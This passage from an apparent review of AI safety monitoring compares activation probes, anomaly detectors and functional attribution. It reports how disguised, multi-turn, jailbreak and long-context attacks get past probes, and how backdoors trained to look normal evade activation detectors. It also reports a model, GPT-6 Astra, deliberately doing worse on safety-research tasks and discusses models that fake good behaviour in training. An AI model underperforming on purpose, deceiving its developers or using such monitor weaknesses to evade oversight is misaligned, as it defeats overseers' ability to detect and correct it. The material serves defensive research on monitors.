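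The training messages were up to about 200 words long. The six test sets covered conversations with an AI assistant, tool use, medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, posts about mental health, and attempts to provoke harmful answers. No test example had more than about 4,000 tokens, perhaps 15 times the length of the longest training messages. Google's short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, and its long prompts averaged over 900,000, at least 90 times as many. Dilution that ruins a probe at Google's lengths might have little effect at 4,000 tokens.

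The high-stakes study also changed the topic and style of the text but kept the same definition of the target, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. The researchers used parts of four test sets during development, so only the mental health posts and the provocations were entirely new. The probes beat every language model except the largest on the provocations, but they did worse than nearly all of the models on the mental health posts. McKenzie and colleagues don't know why the probes did worse on those posts.

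Google's weighted error is a harder test than AUROC or recall at a 1% false positive rate. It tests a threshold chosen in advance, which the other two don't, and a probe's scores can all move up or down on new data. McKenzie and colleagues found signs of this problem. Their probes generally scored the stakes lower than GPT-4o's labels implied, and the scores were especially unreliable on the mental health posts.

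The two studies also differ on which pooling method works best. In the high-stakes study, averages usually beat the maximum and the best window. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this is because whether the stakes are high often depends on the whole conversation. For example, a question about dosage may be trivial or serious depending on what the user said earlier. A request to write malware, however, is usually recognisable from a sentence or two, so a probe can ignore the rest. Neither pooling method is best in general, and a developer needs to know how the evidence of harm is spread through a text before choosing one.

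The high-stakes study also found a hint of dilution. In about 100 handwritten test prompts, putting a dangerous request inside a harmless one could lower the score. One prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street. Jokes and ethical-sounding language, such as a request about "responsible money laundering", sometimes lowered the score too.

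Adding only 32 labelled examples from a test set's own source to the training data noticeably improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. That comparison favours the probe, because the researchers didn't give the language models the same examples. The synthetic data remained useful even when the researchers added 256 real examples. To use this method, a developer needs to notice that the traffic has changed and have some examples of the harm, which is realistic for medical conversations but much less so for a rare kind of attack.

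### Tool use and code

Researchers have also begun to move probes between datasets of AI agent tasks. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) describe work at the bank Barclays, where they built monitors that read an agent's activations just before it acts. One probe predicts whether the next step requires a tool, such as a database search. The monitor can warn when this probe predicts that a tool is needed but the agent is about to answer without one. Another probe rates the risk of the next tool call as low, medium or high.

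Tatsat and Shater trained both probes on one collection of agent transcripts from Nvidia and tested them, without retraining, on a separate benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The risk probe was more sensitive to the change of dataset than the probe for whether a tool was needed. This may be because the researchers assigned the risk labels partly by looking for keywords in tool names and descriptions, and a probe trained on such labels could learn one dataset's naming conventions. Both probes average the last 32 tokens before the action. This keeps a long history from diluting the signal, but the probes then depend on the model having carried any important earlier information forward. They use sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to inspect than raw activations but predicted somewhat less well.

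Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested changes in programming language and changes in problem type separately. They had two language models write programs and then give a yes-or-no verdict on whether each program was correct. A predictor then estimated, without running the program, whether the verdict was right. One test kept the type of problem the same and changed the language between Python, C++ and Java. Another moved between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries.

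Researchers hoped that a probe would transfer better if it read only the part of the activations that determines the verdict. To find that part, they copied pieces of the activations from one judgement into another and looked for those that changed the model's answer. On Qwen3-Coder, the restricted probe's AUROC was higher than that of the model's own stated probability, by 0.11 on familiar data and by 0.09 after a change of programming language. It also beat the best ordinary method by 0.04 on average. But the advantage didn't appear consistently on the other model, gpt-oss-20b, or after a change of benchmark. None of the methods for predicting whether a verdict was right transferred reliably between the benchmarks.

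Predicting whether the program was correct seemed to transfer better, but largely because the predictors detected which problems were difficult. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard problem, one of them correct. A predictor that gives every program for the easy problem the same high score, and every program for the hard one the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty. For either problem alone, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because all ten programs have the same score. Campos and colleagues found that their predictors had only limited ability to rank programs for the same problem. A safety monitor could score well on new data in the same way, by detecting risky topics instead of harmful requests.

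### Which changes hurt probes in particular?

In Google's study, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both happened to miss 8.6% of short attacks, so their results on other attacks can be compared directly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the short attacks as stories, Flash missed 20.7% and the probe 42.5%. On multi-turn attacks, Flash missed 13.5% and the probe 26.3%. Both changes also hurt the other language models, but they hurt the selected probe most.

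Part of the difference may arise because Flash raises alarms more readily. It flagged about 14% of harmless short questions about security, while the probe flagged about 7%. The probe's design also matters. With MultiMax pooling instead of the rolling window, the same probe missed 23.0% of rewritten attacks and 22.0% of multi-turn attacks, much closer to Flash. The probes were trained on only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more training data might narrow the gap further.

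The rewritten attacks also understate what a persistent attacker could do. The researchers first gave the attacking model ten turns and told it after each whether it had got past the monitor. This worked no better than ten independent first attempts, so they kept the simpler method. They counted an attempt as successful if it got past the monitor and obtained an answer at least as harmful as an unguarded model's. An improved prompt raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every request had a 26% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise, but it would still be far above 26%. The researchers don't claim to have made adaptive attacks much less successful.

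When attacks used known jailbreaks, the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.5% of them. The selected probe missed only 2.4%, a lower rate than for the same kind of attack without a jailbreak, even though its training data included no jailbreaks. Perhaps the strange wording of many jailbreaks makes a prompt look more suspicious. Flash missed 8.7%, about the same as before.

Long inputs are mainly a problem for probes that average over the whole text, but they can also make a language model miss more attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three models, missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. Flash and Pro did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones. The long attacks used different malicious requests, so length may not explain all of these differences, but no other cause seems likely to make Flash Lite miss attacks nearly five times as often while the larger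 models improved. This result comes from one small model from 2025 with one set of instructions, and newer small models may do better. For now, a developer who chooses a small language model to save compute should test it on the longest inputs it will read, because Flash Lite's failure on long attacks could not be predicted from its results on short ones.

Probes and language-model monitors also need different repairs for long inputs. A developer can change a probe's pooling and still train it on short texts. A language-model monitor can judge a long text in separate pieces, but it may then miss an attack that makes sense only across several pieces, such as a multi-turn attack. Google's tests examined long prompts and multi-turn conversations separately, whereas an agent that works for hours produces a long, multi-turn record that also contains tool results and its own earlier actions. A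 probe that can detect one malicious request in a million tokens of code may still miss a plan spread over a hundred ordinary-looking steps.

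## Can a monitor catch a failure that nobody anticipated?

Google varied the length and disguise of its test attacks, but all of them were requests for help with a cyberattack, the harm its researchers had labelled. A released model may fail in a way that nobody thought to label. A supervised probe might detect such a failure, but nothing in its training makes this likely.

Suppose a probe reads two activations. One rises when a user asks about weapons, and the other rises when the model hides a mistake. If the training examples contain no hidden mistakes, the second activation stays at zero and its weight has no effect on the loss. Training leaves that weight near its starting value, or shrinks it to zero if the developer penalises large weights. The finished probe has therefore not learned to detect hidden mistakes, however clearly they show in the activations.

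Anomaly detection is meant to work without labelled failures. The developer collects a trusted set of exchanges in which the model behaved well, then flags new exchanges that differ too much from it. The developer doesn't have to predict the failure, but still has to choose how to measure the difference.

### Distance from trusted activations

A common method is to record the model's activations on the trusted set and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation vector x is

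d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The Σ⁻¹ makes a difference count for more if it lies in a direction in which trusted activations rarely vary. For example, take two activations with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The formula becomes

d² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of them. Three invented exchanges might score as follows:

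| Exchange | Activations | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long technical question | (2, 2) | 2.1 | Passed |
| A request for a soup recipe in Welsh verse | (2, −2) | 6.3 | Flagged, though harmless |
| A polite request for help with forging an invoice | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 | Passed, though harmful |

The first two exchanges are equally far from the mean in a straight line. The recipe gets a much larger distance because its two activations have opposite signs, which is rare in the trusted set. The forgery request looks like ordinary office work. To catch it, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.6, which would also flag 84% of trusted exchanges.

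In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed with real images that such a detector can score an unfamiliar case as ordinary. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped.

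Even when the activations contain the difference, the detector may give it too little weight. On larger image networks, Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to pick out the most useful directions, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse for others, so a developer who doesn't know what failure to expect can't choose directions this way.

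They found a similar problem with detectors that flag inputs on which a classifier is uncertain. Such a detector can flag an ordinary input because it is ambiguous, and can miss an unfamiliar one because the classifier is confidently wrong about it. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

These were image classifiers. A language model should represent many more distinctions, because it learns to predict all kinds of text. Missing features are therefore probably less of a problem for monitors of language models, but irrelevant features may be more of one, since most differences between two conversations have nothing to do with harm.

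### Changes in the traffic as a whole

A developer can also compare this week's traffic with last month's, without judging individual exchanges. A common tool, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and estimates how often chance alone would produce one that large. The test needs no labels, and the developer can apply it to inputs, to outputs (such as a monitor's scores), or to feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

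*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposed comparing attributions computed as Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For a linear model with independent inputs, input i contributes aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where aᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average. The detector is a second classifier trained to tell old attributions from new ones. An AUROC near 0.5 means it does no better than chance, so the model appears to be using its inputs as before.

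The first three cases in the table follow their examples.

| What changes | Test on each input | Test on outputs | Test on attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds two inputs, and they swap ranges | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The model multiplies two inputs, and they become correlated | Misses it | Should detect it | Detects it |
| An input that the model ignores shifts | Raises an alarm | Stays quiet | Stays quiet |
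| The inputs stay the same, but the right answers change | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

In the first case, one input's range shifts from 0–1 to 1–2, and the other's shifts from 1–2 to 0–1. Their sum has the same distribution as before, but the first input's average contribution rises by 1 and the second's falls by 1. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats this example with 50,000 samples, and the test again found no difference in the predictions.

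In the second case, Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each input alone detected no significant change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while the p-values for the attributions were below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. They don't report a test on the outputs, but one should also detect the change, because the average product of the two inputs rises from 0 to 0.2.

The fourth case matters most for safety. Suppose a harmless phrase becomes slang for a drug, but people type it as often as before. The inputs and everything a fixed model computes from them stay the same, so comparing inputs, outputs or attributions can't reveal the change. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't overcome such limits and offer it as a source of hints for engineers.

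A developer also can't tell from an alarm whether performance has suffered. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) describes how to estimate which shifted inputs caused a loss of performance. To check such estimates, the researchers undo part of the shift and see whether performance recovers as predicted. This check requires labels and the original version of each input, which are available in an experiment but rarely in live traffic.

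Rare failures are also hard for these tests to detect. If a new behaviour appears in a fraction ε of exchanges, it can shift a cumulative distribution by at most ε. With 50,000 exchanges in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level detects only gaps of about 0.9% or more, so one dangerous session in 10,000 would almost never trigger it. Mougan and colleagues also worked with tabular data, where each input has a fixed meaning. Developers of text monitors first have to choose what to measure, such as prompt length, language or a probe's activations.

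### The normal reason for an output

In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for unusual internal causes of a model's output instead of unusual inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) In the trusted examples, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay put. In a new case, it may predict the same picture because it predicts that a thief will replace the diamond with a fake.

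The method would find an explanation for the model's predictions on the trusted set, then check whether it also covers the model's prediction on a new input. Humans would not need to understand the explanation. The method would raise an alarm if the model handled an input in a new way, even if the input looked ordinary, but would let an odd input pass if the model handled it in the usual way.

The trusted set may include some bad reasons, so ARC suggests a cautious rule. The developer assumes bad reasons account for at most a fraction ε of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour could be the complete set of good ones. The monitor flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it. Suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. The first two alone explain 99.5%, so the third might be bad, and the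 monitor flags any case that depends on it. If the third reason is good but rare, this is a false alarm.

Christiano raised a more serious objection to his own proposal. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted examples, a clever new defence against a robber is as abnormal as tampering with the cameras, and the monitor may be equally likely to flag either. In a comment on the proposal on the Alignment Forum, Vaniver argued that the important cases are typically those where we want a system to act for unusual reasons.

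Christiano replied that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable, and that for some uses it may be enough to send every unfamiliar case to a human. He also suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with both sensors, both readings are still normal, but not because the diamond is safe. A monitor that checked for this common cause could in principle accept the defence and flag the tampering. In 2022, ARC had mostly postponed work on this idea because it lacked a workable definition of "explanation".

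### Detectors for "quirky" models

Experiments have used simpler substitutes for such explanations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained each of two models to answer in two ways. The model was supposed to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names in the "Alice" role, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 names in the "Bob" role. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

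The detectors' trusted examples were all easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. A useful detector had to ignore the new names and the greater difficulty and respond to the change in how the model answered. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob. When the researchers added more names, detection on Mistral 7B became harder or stayed the same on every task but one, so the earlier detectors had probably been relying on the name.

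The team combined several kinds of internal measurement with several scoring rules. Some detectors applied Mahalanobis distance to activations, and others compared how densely the trusted examples surrounded each new one. Still others estimated how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, affected the answer. One detector counted sparse autoencoder features that had never appeared in the trusted set.

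The table shows AUROC on four of the tasks. The "best" figures are for the detector that turned out to be most successful, and a developer facing an unknown failure could not know in advance which one that would be.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
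| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked on every model and task. Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.82 across tasks for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Two problems explain some of the failures. Llama often learned the quirk only weakly, and in the population task the answer was "true" for all the easy trusted questions and "false" for the hard ones. But the sentiment quirk was strong and still hard to detect.

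Using many detectors at once would not have helped much. The scores of the Mahalanobis detector and the one that counted new features had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they succeeded and failed in the same places. Detectors based on the effects of attention heads were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results.

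Johnston and colleagues also tested a supervised probe on a kind of failure that its training labels didn't cover. They trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would also recognise faulty answers. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64. On addition it scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Anthropic had got much better results with a similar probe on models with planted deceptive behaviour.

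The detectors did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. This suggests that they respond to something other than a wrong answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection requires. But they may be detecting that the model has recognised a Bob-like name rather than the faulty reasoning that follows. The researchers call the manipulations artificial and warn that the detectors could do no better than chance on real tasks.

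### Functional attribution

A newer method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), compares changes in loss instead of activations. It makes many copies of a model, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, and measures how the loss changes on trusted examples and on the new case. The new case has no known correct answer, so its loss measures how strongly each copy still supports the original model's answer. If two cases depend on the same parts of the network, the same weight changes should raise the loss on both.

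For example, suppose that four altered copies have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a trusted example. A new case with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it and looks normal. A case with losses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that the model produced its answer in some other way. The basic score is the average correlation over all trusted examples:

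score(x) = meanᵢ corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here zᵢ is a trusted example, ŷ is the original model's answer to x, ℓ is the loss, and the correlation is computed over the altered weights w. A low score triggers an alarm.

Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, behaviours that someone plants in a model so that a secret trigger sets them off. On an image benchmark covering seven attacks and four datasets, a defence scores higher for stopping attacks and lower for losing accuracy on ordinary images, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The method scored up to 0.93 when it judged images one at a time, against 0.83 for the best earlier defence. It scored 0.97 when it could also compare the test images with one another. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score, so a developer who had to set one in advance would probably do worse. When only 0.1% of the training images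 contained the trigger, the method scored 0.63 judging images one at a time and 0.70 comparing them, against 0.59 for the best earlier defence. Part of this fall may come from weaker backdoors, since stopping an attack that seldom works adds little to the score.

The language model results, again in AUROC, were stronger:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four earlier detectors | Functional attribution |
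|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag triggers a hostile reply, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The same, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A user biography that implies a software engineer triggers the reply | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to leave activations looking normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, functional attribution has its clearest advantage over detectors that read activations. However, the researchers trained the last backdoor to evade those detectors but not functional attribution. An attacker who knew about it might train against it too.

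The method also takes much more compute. With 100 altered copies, for example, a developer would have to run each exchange through the network 100 more times. Keenan and colleagues propose first screening exchanges with an activation-based detector that takes little compute, set to a low threshold, and running their method only on those it flags. But Mahalanobis distance, one such detector, barely beat guessing on the software engineer backdoor, so as a first stage it would either miss many backdoor cases or flag most of the traffic.

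### Why planted backdoors may be an easy test

Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because nobody can reliably produce models that reason deceptively on their own. They hope that methods that work on backdoors will also work on failures that arise naturally in training. ARC recommended backdoors for similar reasons in 2022, but called them much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately wanted to draw.

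The results may not carry over. The theory behind functional attribution assumes a hidden mechanism that doesn't interfere with normal performance. Such a mechanism should depend mostly on "flat" directions, meaning changes to the weights that hardly affect the loss on trusted data. Keenan and colleagues found this pattern in a toy image network with about 12,500 weights. The 208 least flat directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for ordinary images, but reaching 90% for images with the trigger took 1,605 directions. However, a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks probably uses the same skills it needs for honest coding, so there may be no separate mechanism to detect.

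The method has had some success beyond backdoors. It separated unfamiliar and deliberately altered images from ordinary ones, and it distinguished the two ways of answering in EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models. The older detectors also did best on arithmetic, so a test on the sentiment quirk would be more informative.

A failure can also be too common to look anomalous. GPT-6 Astra did worse work on tasks that looked like safety research. If a developer's trusted set included many such sessions, the detector would treat poor work on them as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that their method got only gradually worse as the share of the trusted set containing the backdoor's trigger rose to 5%. This suggests that a few stray examples do little harm, but not that the method would work if the fault affected most of the trusted examples of a task. The method needs trusted examples in which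 both the model's reasoning and its answers were normal, and developers can usually check only the answers.

Deliberate deception raises a similar difficulty. Christiano hoped that a model which behaved well only to get through training would use a different mechanism when it turned against its developers. Its reasoning would differ in that it had concluded it could now succeed, but it would still be choosing whatever action best served its own goals, as it had all along. Whether a detector finds an anomaly depends on how finely it distinguishes between the model's reasons for acting, and no experiment has settled how to do that without flagging many harmless novelties.

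### When is detection possible in theory?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone. They measured its error as

R = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out

where R_in is the error on familiar data, R_out is the error on unfamiliar data, and α is the unfamiliar share. Detection is "learnable" if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error, given enough familiar examples, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be within a stated range of possibilities.

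Learning the best detector of unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone has been proved impossible without restrictions on the data. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose the unfamiliar cases could be either all harmless-looking invoice requests or all bomb-making instructions. The familiar examples are the same in both scenarios, so the algorithm must produce the same detector for both, although the best detector would differ.

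Detection can fail even without overlap, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps. A new case in a gap may be a failure or a familiar kind of case that the developer hasn't sampled yet. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, but they found conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

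Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that detection may not be learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, but prove that it is learnable if every unfamiliar case is more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept any case within τ of a trusted example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as trusted examples cover more of the familiar cases. Detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap and the density of the data changes smoothly enough.

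Without a limit on how widely the familiar data spread, nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough. Even with a limit, the number can be enormous. If familiar cases fill a cube ten times as wide as τ, the cube contains 100 cells of width τ in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. Real activations do not fill their space evenly, which reduces the number needed. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have favourable properties and benchmarks do not represent the worst case.

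Monitors of deployed models often face less favourable conditions. Malicious requests resemble security professionals' questions, so there may be no gap between their activations, and an attacker can make a request look more ordinary. The required gap is more plausible when a model starts using a tool it has never used before.

Most defenders of anomaly detection accept that it can't guarantee success. Johnston and colleagues think it could be useful where the stakes are low and a developer can collect anomalies as they occur and use them to improve the detector. They found that detectors with access to unlabelled test cases did modestly better than those with only trusted examples. Catching a dangerous failure the first time it happens is harder, and they think this needs better detectors and tests.

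A developer could make such tests from failures it already knows about. It would keep all examples of one failure out of the detector's design, then check whether the detector finds them. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that success with one failure is weak evidence of success with the next, so the developer would need to repeat the test with failures that have little in common. It would also need to review a random sample of unflagged traffic, as with OpenAI's probes.

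## Do monitors and safety findings survive a change of model?

The tests described so far changed the traffic or the kind of failure, but not the monitored model. Developers also compress the model to save memory, fine-tune it on new data, or replace it with a newer model or a smaller student. A probe may stop working after such a change without an error message, because it still scores every exchange.

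### Why a probe belongs to one model

The same position in an activation vector can carry different information in different models. Suppose a model has two activations per token and represents a harmful request as (0.8, 0.6). A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0 scores the request 0.8 and flags it. A second model makes the same distinctions, but its activations are rotated by 90 degrees, so it represents the request as (−0.6, 0.8). The same probe scores the request −0.6 and doesn't flag it.

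In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested whether probes trained on one model work on another, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers of width 4,096, and the probes could not have run on the other model if the widths had differed. The probes predicted either which answer to a trivia question the model would choose or which answer was correct. Their average AUROC was 0.966 on the model they were trained on and 0.48, no better than guessing, on the other model.

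### Compression and fine-tuning

Smaller changes may leave the axes roughly in place. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then retested the same probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. These included quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, which add weights that a developer can keep separate or merge into the model.

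| Update | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Tests in which AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families of methods | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, adapter merged | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the new weights rather than from how the developer serves them. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and lost at least 0.05 in 57% of all tests. Probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording lost that much in only 8%.

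AUROC also understates the practical loss. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 in AUROC, but the median loss in recall at a 1% false positive rate was 12 percentage points.

The updated model's activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated model regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the result. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The method requires the old model or its saved activations, and a developer still needs labelled examples to confirm that the repair worked and that the old threshold still suits the scores. Duan tested only two fairly small models, and a new round of full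 training could change activations more than an adapter does.

### Measuring from shared anchors

A probe could transfer to a completely different model if both models' activations were expressed in the same terms. Bakker and Louizos, who work at Qualcomm, do this by running a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, through every model. They then replace each activation vector with a list of its angles to the anchors' vectors.

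Suppose the first model in the earlier example represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The harmful request is 37 degrees from the first anchor and 53 degrees from the second. In the second model, the anchors are rotated with everything else, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the angles are still 37 and 53 degrees. A probe trained on the angles therefore gives the same score in both models. Real models are not rotated copies of each other, so their angles agree only approximately.

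The researchers join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x) and compute, for each anchor aᵢ,

rᵢ(x) = arccos[ g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ]

With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers, whatever its width or depth. Using all layers avoids having to match layers between models. To move the probe to a new model, a developer runs the anchors through that model once, without labelling anything or retraining the probe.

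The main tests used six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and a separate group of four for mathematics. Each model took a turn as the new one. The last column shows results for whichever other model's probe had done best on the remaining models. Choosing that probe required labels for the remaining models but not for the new one.

| What the probe predicts (AUROC) | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Anchored probe from another model |
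|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

For the two safety tasks, each model replied to the prompts and Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies as safe or unsafe. The probe learned to predict that label from the activations of the model that wrote the reply, so it is a distilled copy of Llama Guard. Its AUROC therefore measures agreement with Llama Guard rather than how accurately it identifies unsafe replies.

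The paper reports that moved probes keep an average of at least 85% of their advantage over guessing within each kind of task, though the figure for BeaverTails alone is 81%. The loss is larger at a fixed false positive rate of 10%, where recall fell from 82% to 64% on BeaverTails and from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat. A system that blocks replies would need a far lower false positive rate, at which the loss could be larger still.

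Transfer also failed in ways that would be hard to predict. The poor TruthfulQA result came mainly from Llama-3.2-3B, where every probe from another model scored close to chance, although the model's own probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions least accurately, and probes generally transferred worse to models that did badly on the task. Trivia probes transferred successfully to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI outside the original groups, but a transferred maths probe scored 0.52, compared with about 0.79 for one trained on GPT-OSS itself. On Toxic-chat, the transferred probe scored 0.67, but GPT-OSS's own probe reached only 0.73, so most of that shortfall isn't due to the transfer.

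Model size was less of an obstacle. A trivia probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 when applied to a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model.

Anchors also helped when the researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary probes on two Qwen models lost 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC, while anchored probes lost at most about 0.04. Duan had found ordinary probes to be most stable on this same set of safe and unsafe requests. The loss evidently depends on the details of the fine-tuning, so a probe that still works after one update may fail after the next.

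### When the data change too

A developer may want to build a probe on a public model with public data and then use it on a private model with its own traffic. Bakker and Louizos tested this by changing the dataset as well as the model:

| Training data → test data (AUROC) | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails → Toxic-chat | 0.727 | 0.702 | 0.651 |
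| Toxic-chat → BeaverTails | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.796 |
| Competition maths → school maths | 0.630 | 0.753 | 0.705 |

In mathematics, the anchored probe did better on a new model than the ordinary probe did on the model it was trained on. The safety results are less encouraging, especially when the probe was trained on BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, and tested on Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations with users. A developer who trains a probe on test prompts and then monitors live traffic makes a similar change. Most of the loss came from the change of data. An anchored probe trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.875. Training on BeaverTails instead lowered the score to 0.702, and changing the model lowered it by another 0.05.

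The anchors may be part of the problem, because they came from the training dataset and Toxic-chat conversations lay slightly further from them. The researchers also tried drawing half the anchors from each dataset. With training on BeaverTails and testing on Toxic-chat, this raised recall from 25% to 36% at a 10% false positive rate, but AUROC averaged over both directions fell. The researchers have not yet tested the method on long or multi-turn conversations.

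### Does a student stay as safe as its teacher?

Even if a probe works perfectly on a new model, that model may produce more harmful replies than the old one. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one for customers to use, and they may have tested the large model's safety much more thoroughly than the smaller one's.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three smaller models safer by training them with LoRA on a teacher model's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini. They then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of these prompts.

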